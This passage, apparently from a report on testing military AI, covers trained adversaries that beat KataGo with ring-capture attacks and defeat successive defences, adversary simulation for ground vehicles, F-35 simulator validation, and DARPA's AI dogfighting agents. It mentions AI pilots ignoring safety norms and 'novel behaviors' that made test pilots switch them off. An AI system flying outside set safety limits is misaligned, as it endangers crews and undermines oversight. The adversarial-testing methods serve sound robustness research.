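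This requires what Wang and colleagues call gray-box access, which means the attacker can feed any position into the network and see the output, but cannot read the network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this access. A military test team would already have it, while an enemy would need a captured, stolen or exported copy.

An opponent that has just started training learns little if it loses every game to a very strong program. Wang and colleagues therefore started with early, weaker versions of the program and moved to a stronger one whenever the opponent's win rate passed a set level. Later they also let the program search more deeply before each move.

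A perfect Go player that took each colour equally often would lose at most half its games to anyone. The exploitability of a real player is the amount by which its best possible opponent exceeds that level:

*E(v)* = max *W(a, v)* − ½

No one can calculate this maximum for a game as large as Go. But any opponent that testers train gives a lower bound on it, because the best possible opponent does at least as well.

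### The ring that defeated KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search improves on those suggestions. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. With no search, KataGo played about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players. With 4,096 visits, it was much stronger than the best humans.

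The first attack took 20.4 days of computing on one V100 graphics chip, 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The opponent led KataGo to pass while behind under the scoring rules in use, then passed as well and won. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the same opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

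They trained a new opponent against the repaired program, and it found a different weakness. It coaxes KataGo into building a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, then captures the whole ring. This opponent took 2,223 chip-days to train, about three weeks on 100 chips and 14% of KataGo's own training. It also beat KataGo without the added rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
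|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

In the second row, KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 47 percentage points. More search helps, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it lost, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. A supervisor who relied on this estimate would have had almost no warning.

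The opponent beats KataGo, which beats everyone else, but it plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. A ranking based on ordinary games can't represent this circular pattern, and for the same reason, good results against ordinary opponents don't rule out a weakness to an unusual one. Professionals and enthusiasts had played with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness.

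A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack by studying the trained opponent's games, then used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several more Go programs in the same way. The trained opponent did much worse against programs it had not faced in training, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The idea behind the attack was therefore more dangerous than the network that discovered it, because people could adapt the idea to each new program.

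### Three defences and their replacements

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's training games from positions containing such rings. By May 2023 a new version, using only 32 visits, won all 50 of its test games against the original ring opponent. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent for another 1,155 chip-days. The retrained opponent won 47% of 400 games against the same version of KataGo, even though KataGo now had 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but built them slightly differently.

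In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for Go programs. They expected Go to favour defenders because the programs play far better than people, the rules allow only a limited set of moves, and a human can explain the known weakness to a novice.

The first defence was the developer's own training of KataGo on ring positions, which had continued and grown. The second was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest opponent, and then a new opponent trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, Tseng and colleagues built a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer suspected that this made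 large rings hard to judge.

They trained new opponents against each defended program:

| Defence | How the new opponent wins | Defender's visits | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Induces KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Captures a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Captures a ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
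| Nine-round arms race | Captures an elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Captures an elongated ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Captures a ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacks took far less computing than KataGo's training. The opponent that obtained the gift of two stones used 6% as much, and the one with the elongated ring used less than 5%.

The defences did make some attacks harder. The opponent with the elongated ring stopped improving at a win rate of 4% against a program using 4,096 visits, and the final program of the arms race beat all eight opponents from the earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. However, most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. Humans hardly notice the differences and can defend against all of them equally well, but the network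 seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a different network had it too. A program that trains only against copies of itself may never see the strange positions it misjudges. They suggest training against many more kinds of attack, but in their arms race, producing the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences.

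These results are dated, since they cover versions of KataGo no newer than May 2024. But they still hold a lesson for testers of any learned system, which is that rerunning an old attack after a repair shows only that the old attack has stopped working. Sitorus and colleagues found the same with ships. A programme that repairs a weapon's software therefore also needs to budget for a newly trained opponent.

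### A3GENT and the simulated ground battle

The University of Michigan leads the Automotive Research Center, the US Army's centre of excellence for simulating ground vehicles, according to DVIDS's *ARC review demonstrates how digital engineering, collaboration deliver tech at speed* (2026). In 2025 the centre started a project called Army Adaptive Adversary Generation Technology, or A3GENT. Ghaith Rabadi of the University of Central Florida directs the work, with colleagues there and at the University of Toledo.

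The Automotive Research Center's project summary *A3GENT* criticises current Army simulations for relying mainly on scripted, predictable enemy forces. The Army is developing AI systems called virtual crew members and digital advisors, and the researchers worry that systems that have faced only scripted enemies will be brittle in the field. They want to build opponents that learn good tactics, coordinate as a team and behave in unfamiliar ways, so that the AI under test cannot adapt to just one style of enemy. They also plan to feed live intelligence into the simulation to keep its scenarios current.

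In May 2026 Soykan, Rabadi and Bochenek presented *CombatEnv*, a simulation framework for stress-testing autonomous control software against an adversary. It follows Gymnasium, a widely used standard for exchanging observations, actions and rewards between learning programs and simulators, so testers can swap one opponent for another without rebuilding the simulator.

The standard also forces designers to simplify combat. They have to decide in advance what each side can observe and do, and may leave out an enemy that withdraws, waits a week for reinforcements or hides among civilians. They also need a formula that turns the course of the battle into numbers.

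The reward formula largely determines how the opponent behaves. Another A3GENT paper from May 2026 covers reward shaping, which adds smaller intermediate rewards to guide learning, for ground vehicles with several objectives. If an opponent earns 10 points for destroying a vehicle and 1 point for each minute it holds a bridge, it will leave the bridge to chase a vehicle whenever the chase is sure to succeed and takes it away for less than ten minutes. If holding the bridge earns 3 points a minute instead, the same learning method produces an opponent that usually stays there. Both opponents could be skilful, but they would test different weaknesses in the system they face.

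### Who moves first

A third paper, which won a best-paper award at an Army vehicle technology symposium in August 2026, treats ground combat as a Stackelberg game. In such a game a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and chooses the best reply. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general form of the leader's problem:

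maximise *U*ₗ(*x*, *y*\*(*x*)), over all leader strategies *x*

Here *U*ₗ is the leader's payoff and *y*\*(*x*) is the follower's best reply to *x*. In a test of finished software, the frozen system is the leader and the trained opponent is the follower.

An invented example shows why the order matters. A vehicle must cross enemy territory through a valley or along a ridge, and the enemy has enough troops to ambush one of the two routes. The table gives the vehicle's chance of getting through:

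| | Ambush in the valley | Ambush on the ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle takes the valley | 20% | 80% |
| Vehicle takes the ridge | 80% | 40% |

If the vehicle's software always takes the same route and the enemy knows which, the ridge is the better choice, and the vehicle gets through 40% of the time. If the enemy has to place its ambush first and the vehicle can see it, the vehicle gets through 80% of the time. If neither side knows the other's choice, the vehicle does best to choose at random, taking the valley 40% of the time and the ridge 60%. This gives it a 56% chance of getting through whatever the enemy does, even if the enemy has studied the software thoroughly.

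The same distinction affects how engineers train a robust system. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that adversarial training is a Stackelberg game only if, before each update to the system, the opponent trains until it stops improving. If both sides learn at the same speed, they play a simultaneous game, which has a different solution. An engineer who cuts the opponent's training short to save time may therefore solve a different problem from the one intended.

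Training a new follower after every change to the leader takes a lot of computation. The award-winning paper uses hypernetworks, neural networks that generate the weights of other networks. In principle, one hypernetwork could supply suitable opponents for many situations without separate training runs. An opponent that is too strong too early can also prevent the system from learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) restrains the opponent at first and gradually makes the environment harder. Systems trained this way outperformed the alternatives on two tasks.

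The Automotive Research Center's summary gives no results for A3GENT, such as win rates or faults that its opponents have found in a vehicle's software. The centre did report results for an earlier project led by Michigan researchers. According to its *Technical Talk Abstracts* (2024), that project's program evolved increasingly complex off-road scenes that degraded a simulated vehicle's performance, and it could find weaknesses at several stages of development. But the program arranged difficult surroundings, as RAPT does, and did not train an enemy to fight back.

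### Why a failed attack does not prove safety

A trained opponent may lose because the system is robust or because the opponent is weak. In the Go arms race, the opponents from rounds five, six and eight did rather poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, which made those versions look safer. The opponent from round nine then beat all of them, even when they used deep search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier opponents had got stuck on mediocre strategies during training.

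Testing against a trained opponent can introduce two errors. The opponent may be worse than the best response, and its measured win rate may differ from its true one because testers played only a limited number of games. In *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains*, Ahuja (2026) derives bounds that separate these errors and tests the approach on the game Battleship. Playing more games reduces only the second error. When the May 2023 version of KataGo won 50 games out of 50, testers could conclude with 95% confidence that this opponent would win less than about 6% of the time, but that bound did not apply to the opponent's next version, which won 47%.

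A failed attack is still informative if testers report how hard they tried. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness partly by the computing needed to train a winning opponent. For example, testers could report that no opponent trained for 2,000 chip-days with gray-box access won more than 5% of encounters. A buyer could compare such results for two weapons, and a rival team could try to refute them.

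Weak opponents are a serious concern in military simulation. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) reports that learning programs had not yet surpassed people or hand-written programs in combat simulations for wargaming, and that methods which work in small scenarios often do badly in larger ones. AI pilots have beaten people in simulated dogfights, but a dogfight is a much narrower contest. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024) describes two-against-two games played by real uncrewed boats in the autumn of 2023. Boats following hand-written rules outperformed boats that had trained in a simplified simulator. A tester who used the trained boats as opponents would therefore have overestimated the rule-based boats. Until learned opponents improve, testers should also use scripted and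 human ones.

### How much an artificial enemy resembles a real one

A trained opponent may win in ways that no enemy would attempt. In the boat competition, one strategy was to force an evasive opponent out of bounds, where safety software slowed it down. This would not work in open water, so, like the faults in Millennium Challenge, it reveals a weakness of the exercise. Civilian researchers have tried to make artificial opponents more controllable. In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a nearby car to act as an examiner, and testers can adjust how aggressive it is. A military version could start with a particular enemy's known habits and gradually depart from them.

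The strangeness of an attack is a weak reason to dismiss the failure it causes. No sensible Go player would have built positions like those of the ring opponent, yet people copied its method after seeing it work. An enemy could likewise repeat an attack that worked once by luck on the battlefield, without access to the software or any training of its own programs. Testers should ask whether an enemy could physically carry out the attack and whether it would work again.

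Experts can disagree about what the Go results imply for weapons. Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard in a small, well-defined game, it will probably be harder in open-ended settings. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. An attacker in Go has some advantages that a battlefield would not offer, including seeing the whole board, carrying out a plan without accidents, and losing a game without consequence. On the other hand, a battlefield offers many more ways to attack, including through sensors and the communications between vehicles. *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026) describes how an enemy could make small, hidden manipulations that add up over many decisions until a team of machines breaks down, although no single component has failed. The paper's argument is conceptual, but it gives testers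 a good reason to let opponents influence several vehicles over a whole mission.

Results from Go are also unusually trustworthy because the opponent trains in the same game that people play. There is no sim-to-real gap, and anyone with a copy of KataGo can replay a winning attack. An opponent in a ground-combat simulator trains with approximations of terrain, sensors and weapons, so an attack that wins there may not work against a real vehicle.

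## The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment and the cost of a trusted virtual range

Before testers act on a defeat in a simulator, they need reason to believe that the real system would have lost too. The F-35 is a stealth fighter that three US services fly, and the government took eight years to build an F-35 simulator whose results its test officials would accept as evidence. In this simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) at Patuxent River naval air station in Maryland, pilots sit in mock cockpits and fly simulated F-35s against simulated enemies. The F-35 is not autonomous, but testing an autonomous aircraft against a modern enemy in simulation raises the same validation problems.

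### Why the F-35 needed a virtual range

In the JSE, a human pilot flies a simulated F-35 that runs the real aircraft's software. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, supplies a digital model of the aircraft called F-35 In-A-Box. Government engineers connect it to models of terrain, weapons, other aircraft and air defences.

Much of the F-35's operational testing took place in the open air, with up to eight F-35s per mission. Emulators on the ground imitated modern air defence radars, but the programme had only 16. American squadrons that play the enemy also had too few aircraft with modern radars and jammers. In its 2020 annual report, DOT&E called the JSE the only venue "other than actual combat" that could adequately evaluate the F-35 against a near-equal enemy.

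The test plan therefore required 64 scored trials in the simulator, 42% of all the mission trials. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, from the 2023 annual report, breaks them down by mission. The last column applies the earlier formula for failure-free runs, at 95% confidence:

| Mission | Trials | Failure rate that success in every trial would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against enemy aircraft | 11 | Above 24% |
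| Defence against cruise missiles | 22 | Above 13% |
| Combined attack on aircraft, ground targets and air defences | 31 | Above 9% |

These were planned trials, not an adversarial search, although people operated the simulated threats. Because human pilots sat in the cockpits, each mission had to run in real time. A search through thousands of encounters would have needed simulated pilots, whose behaviour engineers would also have had to validate.

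### Eight years instead of two

Lockheed Martin began the work under the name Verification Simulation. In 2015 the F-35 programme office gave the job to a government team and expected it to finish in 2017. The schedule slipped by nearly a year every year until 2021. DOT&E found that the team had underestimated the effort needed to combine so many complex models and get the result accredited (officially accepted for a particular use).

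By 2020 the buildings, cockpits and digital terrain were in place, but several models still did not work properly together, and pandemic travel restrictions kept apart the specialists who could fix them. According to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, the programme office found in August 2020 that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35, so it could not be used for further testing until engineers had fixed it. Three research institutes reviewed the project and concluded in May 2021 that it needed more money, more staff and stronger support.

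The government also depended on Lockheed Martin for F-35 In-A-Box, the model of the aircraft it was testing. DOT&E reported in 2022 that licensing problems with the model had delayed updates to the simulator. The company and the government separately disputed the rights to nine algorithms before a contract appeals board, but the Pentagon told Defense Daily that the JSE did not depend on those algorithms.

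Test crews finished the open-air trials in June 2021 and then waited more than two years for the simulator. Officials accredited it on 1 September 2023, and AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, dates the last of the 64 missions to 21 September. The scored trials took less than a month, after eight years of preparation.

The delay held up the decision on full-rate production, the point at which a programme has shown acceptable performance and reliability, but production continued. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that more than 900 F-35s had already been built, all classed as low-rate production. GAO had warned that the Pentagon would buy a third of its planned F-35s before the decision, which was already more than ten years late, largely because of the simulator. DOT&E sent its classified assessment in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production the next month.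 With so many aircraft in service, the results could influence upgrades and tactics far more than the decision to buy the F-35.

### Comparing the simulator with real flights

A simulation can be accurate enough for one purpose and useless for another, so validation starts with the intended use. If testers want to know whether an F-35 would survive a missile attack, a five-metre error in a runway's position is harmless, but the same error in the missile's miss distance could change the result.

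Next, testers collect live data on open-air ranges, where instruments record the movements of aircraft and ground threats, and computers calculate which simulated shots would have hit. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, an overview of ranges and equipment, calls these recordings essential to the JSE's fidelity. It also notes that the quality of position data varies between ranges, and sometimes between aircraft in the same test, so analysts can struggle to establish what happened.

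Engineers then recreate the flights in the simulator and compare the results, starting with single components such as a radar or a missile. In October 2022 the accreditation authority rated 74% of the component packages as likely to pass. By then the team was concentrating on the whole system, because accurate components can still produce wrong results together. For example, if a radar model reports a target's position half a second late, an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second is 150 metres from the position the missile model uses.

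IDA, the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommends designed experiments to choose the live and simulated runs, and formal statistical tests to compare them. Metts and Miller (2023), in *Development of Wald-Type and Score-Type Statistical Tests to Compare Live Test Data*, fit one statistical model to the live results and another to the simulated ones, then test whether the two differ. For a single hit rate, a simple version of the test is

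*W* = (*p*ₗ − *p*ₛ)² / (*e*ₗ² + *e*ₛ²)

where *p*ₗ and *p*ₛ are the live and simulated hit rates, and *e*ₗ and *e*ₛ are their standard errors, which measure the uncertainty from limited numbers of shots. If the simulator matched reality, *W* would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

If a simulator gave a missile an 80% hit rate over 1,000 runs and live crews hit with 13 of 20 shots, or 65%, *W* would be about 2.0 and the test would detect no difference. With 52 hits from 80 live shots, also 65%, *W* would be about 7.5 and the simulator would fail. Extra simulated runs would hardly help, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the live shots. A simulator can therefore pass simply because testers had little live data to compare it with.

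Finally, officials decide where the model is good enough to use. They accredited the JSE "with limitations" despite 65 known deficiencies in the aircraft model, the simulated battlespace, and other friendly and enemy systems. The team had given priority to faults that could make a trial invalid, and DOT&E judged the measures for handling the rest adequate. The count alone is a poor measure of how serious the deficiencies are, because one wrong missile model could matter more than dozens of minor faults.

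### Starting again with each software release

When the aircraft's software changes, engineers have to update the model and repeat much of the validation. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, from the 2025 annual report, describes this process for the next version of the model. The matching aircraft software first flew in December 2021 and needed at least 13 iterations instead of the planned three. Engineers began adding the new model to the JSE in August 2024. They planned a first version with only limited checks for the end of 2025, and formal accreditation at Patuxent River early in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. On that schedule, the simulator would be ready for scored tests about five years after the software's first flight.

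The programme planned to pay for only two more releases of the aircraft model after that one. DOT&E wants a new model for every release of new capabilities, since otherwise pilots in the simulator would be testing an aircraft that the services no longer fly.

The JSE has grown beyond the F-35's first operational test. The Air Force planned to open a second site at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada by the end of 2025, with up to 12 F-35 cockpits and four for the F-22, another stealth fighter. Budget entries collected by HigherGov include cockpits for pilot training, simulated enemy aircraft and a model of the F-15EX fighter. *Space Force teaming with Air Force on Joint Simulation Environment* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Space Force is adding its own capabilities.

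The friendly aircraft in these plans all have pilots. The 2025 edition of DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* separately recommends a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems, which would run their actual hardware and software in realistic conditions. The JSE could supply some of the enemy models for such a range, but developers would still have to validate what the autonomous system's sensors perceive. That validation matters more when there is no pilot to notice that something looks wrong.

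### Models fitted to results and models built from physics

Engineers can fit a model to live results or build it from physics. To fit a model of a missile, an analyst uses the results of live shots to find a formula that links range, height and speed to the chance of a hit. The formula can be accurate even if nobody fully understands why the missile behaves as it does. But it is reliable only under conditions like those of the live shots, because outside them it is extrapolating.

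A physics model calculates the outcome from properties such as thrust, drag and radar power. It can describe flights that nobody has made, provided that the equations include everything important and the numbers in them are right. For a basic radar, the greatest distance at which it detects an aircraft is

*R* = *k* · (*Pσ*)^¼

where *P* is the radar's power, *σ* measures how strongly the aircraft reflects radar waves, and *k* covers the antenna, the receiver and other factors. Engineers can measure *σ* for an F-35 and check the equation against American radars. For an enemy radar they may have only an estimate of *P*.

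Suppose analysts expect an enemy radar to detect an attacking aircraft at 60 km, and the aircraft releases its weapon at 70 km. In the simulator, the aircraft always attacks undetected. If the real radar has twice the estimated power, its range grows by a factor of 2^¼, or 19%, to 71 km, and it detects the aircraft before the release. The radar range equation is correct, but the power estimate entered into it is wrong. A fitted model would not solve this, because the analysts have no live trials against the enemy's radar to fit it to.

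### The enemy is the hardest part to check

The JSE's models of enemy systems are the hardest part of the simulation to validate, and they matter most because the JSE's purpose is to show what happens when the F-35 faces those systems. The F-35's makers can check their model of the aircraft by flying it again. They have no access to the latest enemy missile battery, so their model of it depends on engineering judgement and on intelligence, such as intercepted signals or captured equipment. An enemy may also keep some radar settings secret until a war.

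Live stand-ins only partly solve this. Most American radar emulators copy the signals that an enemy radar transmits, but not the processing that lets the radar track a target and resist jamming. A flight against such an emulator can show whether the F-35 detects the radar, but not whether the real radar would keep tracking the F-35 through the jet's jamming. The emulator's design also comes from intelligence, so if its signals match those of the simulated radar, that may mean only that engineers built both from the same estimate.

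Validated threat models are also scarce. DOT&E reported in 2025 that rival powers were developing weapons faster than the United States could produce validated, detailed models of them. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models that the intelligence services had validated. DOT&E had earlier found gaps in the JSE's simulated air, ground and naval threats.

Testers can still find out how much a conclusion depends on an uncertain estimate. In the radar example, they could repeat the mission with half and then twice the expected power, which gives a detection range between 50 and 71 km. An attack from 75 km stays out of range throughout, so the uncertainty doesn't affect it. A commander needs to know that an attack from 65 km works only if the radar is not much stronger than expected.

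### When a search leaves the validated conditions

A search for failures makes these gaps more dangerous. Planners of ordinary trials tend to choose conditions they understand. A search program moves toward whatever conditions improve its score, and these may include a steep dive through heavy jamming that engineers never compared with a real flight. AI pilots behaved differently when they moved from simulators to the X-62A test aircraft, even though nothing was searching for faults in the simulator.

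Let *V* be the part of the scenario space Ω in which engineers have validated the model. It is more useful to search all of Ω and record which failures lie inside *V* than to search *V* alone, because the narrower search would miss many unfamiliar attacks. Failures inside *V* are good evidence against the aircraft. When a failure lies outside *V*, engineers should examine the model first. If they find nothing wrong with it, they can use the failure to decide where to collect live data next.

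The simulator's logs can also help engineers tell its faults from those of the system under test. Because the JSE runs the F-35's actual software, engineers can check what inputs the software received just before a failure. If a real aircraft could have received the same inputs and the software responded badly, the software is at fault, even if the rest of the simulation is crude. The Patriot computer's error over the Tornado would count as a software fault under this check, since an ordinary descent was enough to cause it. If the inputs were impossible, such as a target that jumps a kilometre between two radar sweeps, engineers should repair the simulator and run the encounter again.

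Some failures depend less on the software than on physical events, such as whether a missile can turn sharply enough to hit. In those cases, engineers can weaken the simulated effect they doubt and see whether the failure persists, as happened with air-launched missiles in the Millennium Challenge recount. A presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, notes that "if it's not in the model, it can't come out of the model," so none of these checks reveals a weakness that the simulator cannot represent.

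### Failures that recur in several simulators

Researchers who test automated driving have measured how many failures from one simulator recur in others. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, 2025) studied three AI lane-keeping systems in the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. On a 70-metre road with three bends, one system stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in BeamNG and Donkey.

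Their method, MultiSim, starts with random roads and repeatedly combines and alters the most promising ones. It runs every road in two simulators and favours roads where the car strays far from the centre of the lane by similar distances in both. After the search, the researchers ran selected failures five times each in the third simulator. They counted a failure as valid only if the car left its lane every time.

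| Search method | Share of selected failures that were valid |
|---|---|
| One simulator | 47% |
| Separate searches in two simulators, with results combined afterwards | 65% |
| Both simulators throughout the search (MultiSim) | 70% |

So more than half of the failures found with a single simulator did not recur reliably in others. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the single-simulator method, because its failures had to recur in two more simulators, while the other failures had already passed a check in a second simulator and had to recur only in the third.

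Results also varied widely around the averages. When BeamNG and Donkey agreed on a failure, Udacity confirmed it 99% of the time for one lane-keeping system but only 26% of the time for another, which also used planned waypoints. For the second system, the figure for BeamNG and Udacity was 80%. A tester with only two simulators would not have known which pair was more reliable.

Sorokin and colleagues also trained a program to predict when two simulators would disagree. It predicted disagreement mostly at the boundary between roads where the car passed and roads where it failed. RAPT chooses its tests near this kind of boundary.

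"Valid" in this study means only that three simulators agreed, because the researchers did not test a real car. Udacity and Donkey use the same game engine and similar physics, and the researchers gave all three simulators an asphalt road, green grass and sunshine. Agreement among them could not show how the car would behave in rain.

Weapons simulators would probably share assumptions about the enemy. If two simulators each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong about a missile, both are wrong only 1% of the time. If both use the same intelligence estimate, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, they are wrong together 10% of the time. Adding a third or fourth simulator that uses the same estimate would not reduce that figure.

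Requiring a failure to appear in more than one simulator can also hide real failures. A detailed radar simulator might have reproduced the false missile track near Karbala, but a simpler one could not. Testers who kept only the failures that appeared in both would have discarded this one, even though it was real. When a serious failure appears in one simulator but not another, testers need to find out why, with real equipment if possible, before they discard it.

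## AI pilots from simulated dogfights to the X-62A aircraft

In August 2020 an AI pilot won all five simulated dogfights against a human F-16 pilot. By December 2022 AI programs were flying a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 heavily modified for research. Both events were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. They allow a rare public comparison between combat software in simulation and in the air.

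### The AlphaDogfight Trials

A dogfight is a close-range battle between fighter aircraft. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how APL, the laboratory behind RAPT, organised the 2020 contest for DARPA. Eight teams, from small companies to Lockheed Martin, entered programs that flew simulated F-16s one against one. APL built the simulator around JSBSim, an open-source model of flight physics, and it ran much faster than real time.

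Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, give the exact rules. A fight lasted up to 300 seconds, and nobody fired a simulated shot. Instead, an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone, 2° wide, that extended from its nose. The damage per second was

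*D* = (3000 − *d*) / 2500

where *d* is the distance in feet. That makes 1 unit per second at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and none at 3,000. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it sank below 1,000 feet. If time ran out, the fight was a draw.

Programs could move the controls 50 times per simulated second. The simulator gave each program the state of its own aircraft and the opponent's position, velocity, orientation and remaining health, all without sensor noise.

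### How the agents trained

APL supplied practice opponents of increasing skill. The simplest flew straight and level. A better one recognised the state of the fight and chose a scripted response, such as slowing sharply so a pursuer would overshoot.

APL's best agent learned by self-play, as Go programs do. The newest version fought a pool of frozen earlier versions, and the training software picked the stronger ones more often. When the new version won often enough, APL added a copy of it to the pool. The variety of opponents kept the agent from learning to beat only one. APL also started its agents on easier tasks and moved them towards the full fight in stages.

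An untrained agent almost never gets an opponent into a 2° cone, so Pope and colleagues added intermediate rewards based on expert knowledge of dogfighting. They trained three neural networks for different parts of a fight, and a fourth to choose which of the three controls the aircraft.

In the final on 20 August, Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger, who flew with a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights, mainly with very accurate gun attacks as the aircraft first met. In the last fight, Banger survived the early passes by manoeuvring aggressively out of the agent's plane of turn.

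### What favoured the AI

DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the winning programs had "perfect state information", which no fighter has in combat. Banger's headset did show the opponent's range, height and closing speed, but a person has to read those figures and act on them.

The scoring rewarded fast, precise aim. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 1,250 feet per second close from 3,000 feet to 500 in two seconds. An aircraft that keeps its opponent in the cone throughout does exactly one unit of damage, and the agent can correct its aim 100 times in those two seconds. Damage depends only on distance and angle, with no delay for a bullet's flight.

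The rules Pope and colleagues list also contain no penalty for near-collisions. Warrior Maven, a defence news site, cites a DARPA video in reporting that the agents in the simulated contest had not yet learned to follow safety guidelines or combat training rules, which Banger had followed throughout his career.

The 5–0 result shows that an agent could learn to dogfight at expert level under these rules, which was the question DARPA had asked. By the earlier formula for failure-free runs, however, it rules out only a loss rate above about 45%. Five fights also gave Banger little chance to discover a weakness like the one that trained opponents found in KataGo.

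### Into a real aircraft

DARPA had planned to try the agents on small drones first but skipped that stage and saved a year or more, according to its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In December 2022, agents from four developers flew the X-62A over Edwards Air Force Base in California against simulated opponents. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results.

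A safety pilot could take over at any time. The aircraft also has an automatic system of "safety trips", which dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the X-62A approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the pilot. The Air Force test school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, that every AI test had therefore been no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

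The first dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023. The AI flew defensively at first and attacked later. Edwards Air Force Base announced that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. Two pilots aboard the X-62A had a switch to turn off the AI but did not use it during the dogfights.

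Over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, a release from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that engineers uploaded changes while the jet waited to take off, and that crews switched between versions of an agent in the air. The flights were therefore short trials of many programs and provide little evidence of any one program's reliability.

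Officials refused to say who won, citing national security, so outsiders cannot check whether the AI kept its advantage in real flight. Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the X-62A's agents still received the opponent's data directly, as they had in simulation, instead of working it out from sensors. Search estimates that such data amount to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits every second.

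### Did the AI stop working in the air?

In March 2025, at the launch of CNAS's report on testing military AI, Josh Wallin, who wrote the report, said that DARPA's dogfighting program stopped performing as it had in simulation once it was in a real plane. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* quotes his explanation that many of the "novel behaviors" that had excited the developers were reasons for test pilots to turn off the AI and end the test.

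On this account, the simulator had scored tactics only by damage, while the people in the cockpit also judged them by a second standard. The flight model was not the main problem, and neither was poor sensing, since the agents still received the opponent's data.

DARPA's announcement of the first flights doesn't mention these shut-offs, so Wallin is the main source for this explanation, but other evidence is consistent with it. Breaking Defense reports that the ACE team worked hard to encode safety rules for the AI, sometimes revising the flight control software within a day. According to a DARPA video cited in that report, the X-62A never broke human norms for safe flight. James Valpiani, who commanded the test school, told Defense One that trust in the programme meant "compliance with these well-codified norms". If pilots did end early tests over strange behaviour, one would expect the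 team to do this kind of safety work afterwards, and that work would explain why nobody needed the switch in September 2023.

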